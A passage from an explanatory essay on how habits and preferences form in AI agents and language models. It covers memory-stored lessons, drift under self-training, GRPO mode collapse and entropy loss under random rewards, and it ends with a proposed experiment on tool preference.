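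Agents also save general lessons, which can be harder to remove. Suppose an agent finds a mug in a drawer and notes that it should always search the drawers first. It follows this rule in its next ten tasks, and then someone deletes it. The records of those tasks still show the agent opening drawers first, so it may draw the same lesson from them again. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) calls this error reproduction.

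In one study, agents practised for ten rounds with fixed weights and then attempted new tasks. One version stored the lessons it wrote, while another used each lesson once and discarded it. The version that discarded its lessons succeeded more often in all four comparisons. With Llama-4-Scout on household tasks, it succeeded 54.7 per cent of the time, compared with 26.7 per cent for the version that kept them. With Qwen3-Coder-Next on the same tasks, the success rates were 96.0 and 92.7 per cent.

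Stored lessons can therefore do lasting harm, but the evidence that errors lead to more errors is weaker. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou flagged a lesson if the agent succeeded less often on tasks where it retrieved that lesson. In most of the six settings, lessons drawn from tasks where the agent had retrieved a flagged lesson were more likely to be flagged too. Hard tasks could explain this, since they lower success regardless of the lesson and may keep producing similar lessons.

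*Layered Mutability* (2026) describes a small test in which researchers changed an agent's description of itself, let it accumulate 50 memories, and then restored the original description. The agent's answers remained almost as different from its original answers as they had been before the restoration. The memories may have preserved the change, or their topics may have influenced the answers. Clearing the memories as well would make the input identical to the original, so a model with fixed weights could not retain the change.

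A memory can also influence tasks it is irrelevant to. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) stored facts about users, for example that a user was impatient or was careful with money. These facts led all eight models tested to choose worse settings for tool calls to which the facts did not apply. But the facts described the user, so the result does not show that an agent's own repeated actions have this effect.

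*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a closer parallel to habit, in which an agent learns a convoluted workaround for a simple request to another program and then keeps using it. It presents this as a risk rather than an experimental result. To show that repetition caused such a routine, researchers would have to vary how often an action appears in memory while keeping its success rate constant, and none of these studies did that.

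### Training without reward

A simple model shows how training on a system's own choices could make one choice permanent without any reward. Suppose a system chooses between two equally good actions, A and B, and the probability of A, p, starts at 0.5. In each round, the system makes ten independent choices, and training then sets p to the share that were A. If it chooses A seven times, p becomes 0.7.

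The expected value of p does not change, since the system chooses A on average 10p times out of ten. But chance moves p up or down each round, with a variance of p(1 − p)/10. Writing p′ for the new value of p, this gives

E[p′(1 − p′)] = p − p² − p(1 − p)/10 = 0.9 × p(1 − p)

The quantity p(1 − p) measures how mixed the choices are. It is 0.25 when both actions are equally likely and zero when only one is left. Its expected value shrinks by a tenth each round, to about 0.03 after twenty rounds. By then, about 84 per cent of systems will have settled on a single action, half of them on A and half on B. An action that has disappeared can't return, because the system never produces another example of it.

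Riis (2026) derives the same result for words in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*. The result matches the Wright–Fisher model in genetics, in which one variant of a gene can take over a small population by chance.

In this model, each choice of an action raises that action's share whatever the outcome, so the system has a value-free habit. Miller and colleagues' habit rule behaves almost identically if habit strength alone sets p, the probability of choosing an action. With a learning rate of 0.1, p(1 − p) shrinks on average by 1 per cent per choice, or nearly 10 per cent over ten choices. In both models, however, an action's lead does not grow on average. If p is 0.7, its expected value in the next round is also 0.7.

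The model assumes that training reproduces the observed shares exactly, discards all older data, and samples each action with its learned probability. Under greedy decoding, one choice would take over much sooner, since a lead of six to four in the first round would decide every later choice. Larger samples slow the process. With 1,000 choices per round, p(1 − p) shrinks by only 0.1 per cent each time. Rare behaviour can still disappear, because something with probability p is absent from a sample of M with probability (1 − p)ᴹ. A word that makes up one in 100,000 tokens has a 30 per cent chance of being absent from a sample of 120,000.

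Other training data can slow the process or stop it:

| Training data in each round | Expected p(1 − p) after 20 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Only the latest ten choices | 0.03 | 0 |
| Half from the latest choices, half from the previous data | 0.15 | 0 |
| 90% from the latest choices, 10% fresh data with A and B in equal shares | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Every choice so far, plus five initial examples of each action | 0.24 | 0.23 |

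Keeping some of the old data only delays the collapse. Fresh data keeps bringing back the rarer action, and keeping all the old data makes each new round matter less. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) trained successive models on text by Darwin and Melville, and keeping all past text also prevented the collapse there.

For simple models that predict each word from the two before it, the share of rare words that survived was within 0.03 of the drift calculation's prediction in every generation. The calculation was less accurate for a pretrained language model, which lost more rare words than predicted in the first generation and fewer afterwards. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) similarly describes trained networks as following Wright–Fisher drift plus a measurable bias. A network might therefore come to favour A because it is easier to learn.

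Selection by reward changes the outcome only if the rewards differ. Suppose A succeeds 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent, and training uses only successful choices. The expected share of A then rises from 50 to 60 per cent in the first round, and B can win only through a run of luck. If both succeed equally often, selection removes equal proportions of each, and which one wins still depends on chance.

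Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, found a similar difference when they trained LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B on the models' own text for ten generations. Filtering the text by how well it served a task preserved compositionality, the property that an expression's meaning depends on its parts, but filtering at random did not.

### An early lead in reinforcement learning

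Equal rewards are common in reinforcement learning because many problems have several correct solutions and an automatic checker gives them all the same score. In a widely used method called GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to each problem. Training raises the probability of answers that score above the group's average and lowers the probability of the others.

Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, point out that this objective is indifferent to how the model divides its probability among correct answers. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of two of them. In a simplified version of GRPO, the expected change in one update is

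E[change in ln(p₁/p₂)] = η × A × K × (p₁ − p₂)

Here K is the number of answers in the group, η is the learning rate, and A is the size of the boost for each correct answer. Suppose the two correct answers have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2. In a group of ten, the first gets three boosts on average and the second gets two. Unlike in the drift model, the first answer's lead tends to grow.

A rare correct answer may get no boost. An answer with a probability of 1 per cent appears in only about 8 per cent of groups of eight, and when it is missing, its share falls as other correct answers gain. In a small artificial task with three correct answers, Lochab and colleagues found that even a model that started with equal probabilities ended up with one arbitrary answer dominating.

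In language models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights, a version of GRPO that gives rarer correct answers more credit raised the chance of solving a 2024 AIME problem at least once in 64 attempts by up to 10 percentage points. Accuracy on a single attempt remained competitive, so ordinary GRPO had been suppressing solutions that the models could still have used.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, tested the role of frequency by dividing each reward by how often its outcome occurred. On a grid with four equally good regions, ordinary GRPO settled on one, while the corrected version found all four. They call collapse inevitable under the ordinary objective, but their equation implies that one outcome's lead grows more slowly as wrong answers disappear. If every answer in a group is correct, none scores above average,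 so GRPO reinforces none of them. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) is more cautious, and says the growth of an early lead can reduce variety without claiming that it must.

A model's output becomes less varied when it collapses, but also when it replaces wrong answers with right ones. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) therefore counts the effective number of different solutions among correct answers only. Two solutions used equally often count as 2, while a split of 95 to 5 per cent counts as about 1.2. The rarer solution normally keeps some probability, so later training could still make it more common, whereas an action that has vanished from the drift model cannot return.

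### Why this is not purely value-free

In reinforcement learning, the more often a model takes an action, the more often training can change that action's probability, and the reward determines whether it goes up or down. A common wrong answer therefore loses probability faster than a rare one because training penalises it more often, whereas a value-free habit would grow stronger with every use, regardless of reward. This fits Schmied and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning reduced frequency bias.

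An early preference can still survive if the model never tries a better action, but that preference is closer to a cached value based on too little experience than to a value-free habit.

Random rewards are a better test because they contain no information about which answers are good. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, found that training with random rewards still reduced the entropy of Qwen, Llama and Olmo models. They traced this to clipping, a rule that limits how far an update can change a token's probability. Limiting how far a probability can rise lowers entropy, while limiting how far it can fall raises entropy, and the first effect is stronger with the usual settings. The drop in entropy depends on the model already having strong preferences. In an untrained network, which gives all tokens similar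 probabilities, entropy stayed roughly constant.

Training can therefore strengthen existing preferences in the weights regardless of outcomes. Among the results for real language models, this is the closest to a lasting value-free habit, but it is caused by clipping, a detail of the training method. Without clipping, the effects of random rewards would cancel out on average, no matter how often the model had chosen an action.

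Random rewards can improve accuracy. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of OLMo-2, one from slightly later in training, on identical answers with identical random rewards. When the earlier version had written the answers, its own accuracy rose by 0.6 points on average and the later version's rose by 4.5. The later version's best run went from 13.5 to 80 per cent. The effect therefore depends on luck as well as on what the model could already do. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) lists clipping, test problems in the training data and the strength of the starting model as competing explanations for such gains, and describes the question as open.

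### From a loop to a lasting disposition

A verbal tic in OpenAI's models spread beyond the context in which it was first rewarded. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces it to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality, which favoured metaphors about goblins and other creatures. That personality produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins. The tic also became more common in training samples without the personality, and many examples of it were in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5, which launched without the personality, mentioned goblins even more often.

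Reward started this pattern, so it is not a value-free habit. OpenAI suspects that reusing the models' outputs as training data reinforced it, but did not measure by how much. GPT-5.5 also began training before OpenAI found the cause, so the original reward may have affected that model directly.

For a loop to become a lasting disposition without reward, several links would have to hold:

| Link | Evidence |
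|---|---|
| Repetition in the context makes an action more probable | observed, most clearly for text |
| Saved records influence later runs | observed by Xiong and colleagues |
| A deleted lesson returns through old records | only an association |
| Repetitive training text produces a more repetitive model | observed by Li and colleagues, and by Pipis and colleagues on puzzles |
| Training on an agent's own repeated actions makes them a lasting preference without reward | predicted by the drift model, but conjecture for real agents |
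| A temporary goal survives in the same way | conjecture |

An exact loop is unlikely to survive all of these steps, since it usually ruins the answer and developers can easily filter it out. A clumsy routine that still completes the task is more likely to survive. Inherited goal drift involves only some of these steps, because the new agent still has the old transcript in its context.

Repetition within a context could also speed up drift between rounds of training. The drift model assumes ten independent choices. Suppose instead that they come from two runs of five, and that in each run the agent picks its first action at random and then repeats it. Only two of the ten choices are then independent, so p(1 − p) halves each round and reaches 0.03 after three rounds instead of twenty.

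Researchers could test whether a repeated pattern outlasts its context by giving agents two equally good tools. Agents in one group would see their earlier tool calls while working, and agents in the other would have those calls removed from their context. After each round, the researchers would train each agent on the same number of its own calls, without reward, and measure its tool preference in an empty context. If agents in the first group settled on one tool sooner, repetition in the context would have contributed to a preference that persists without it.
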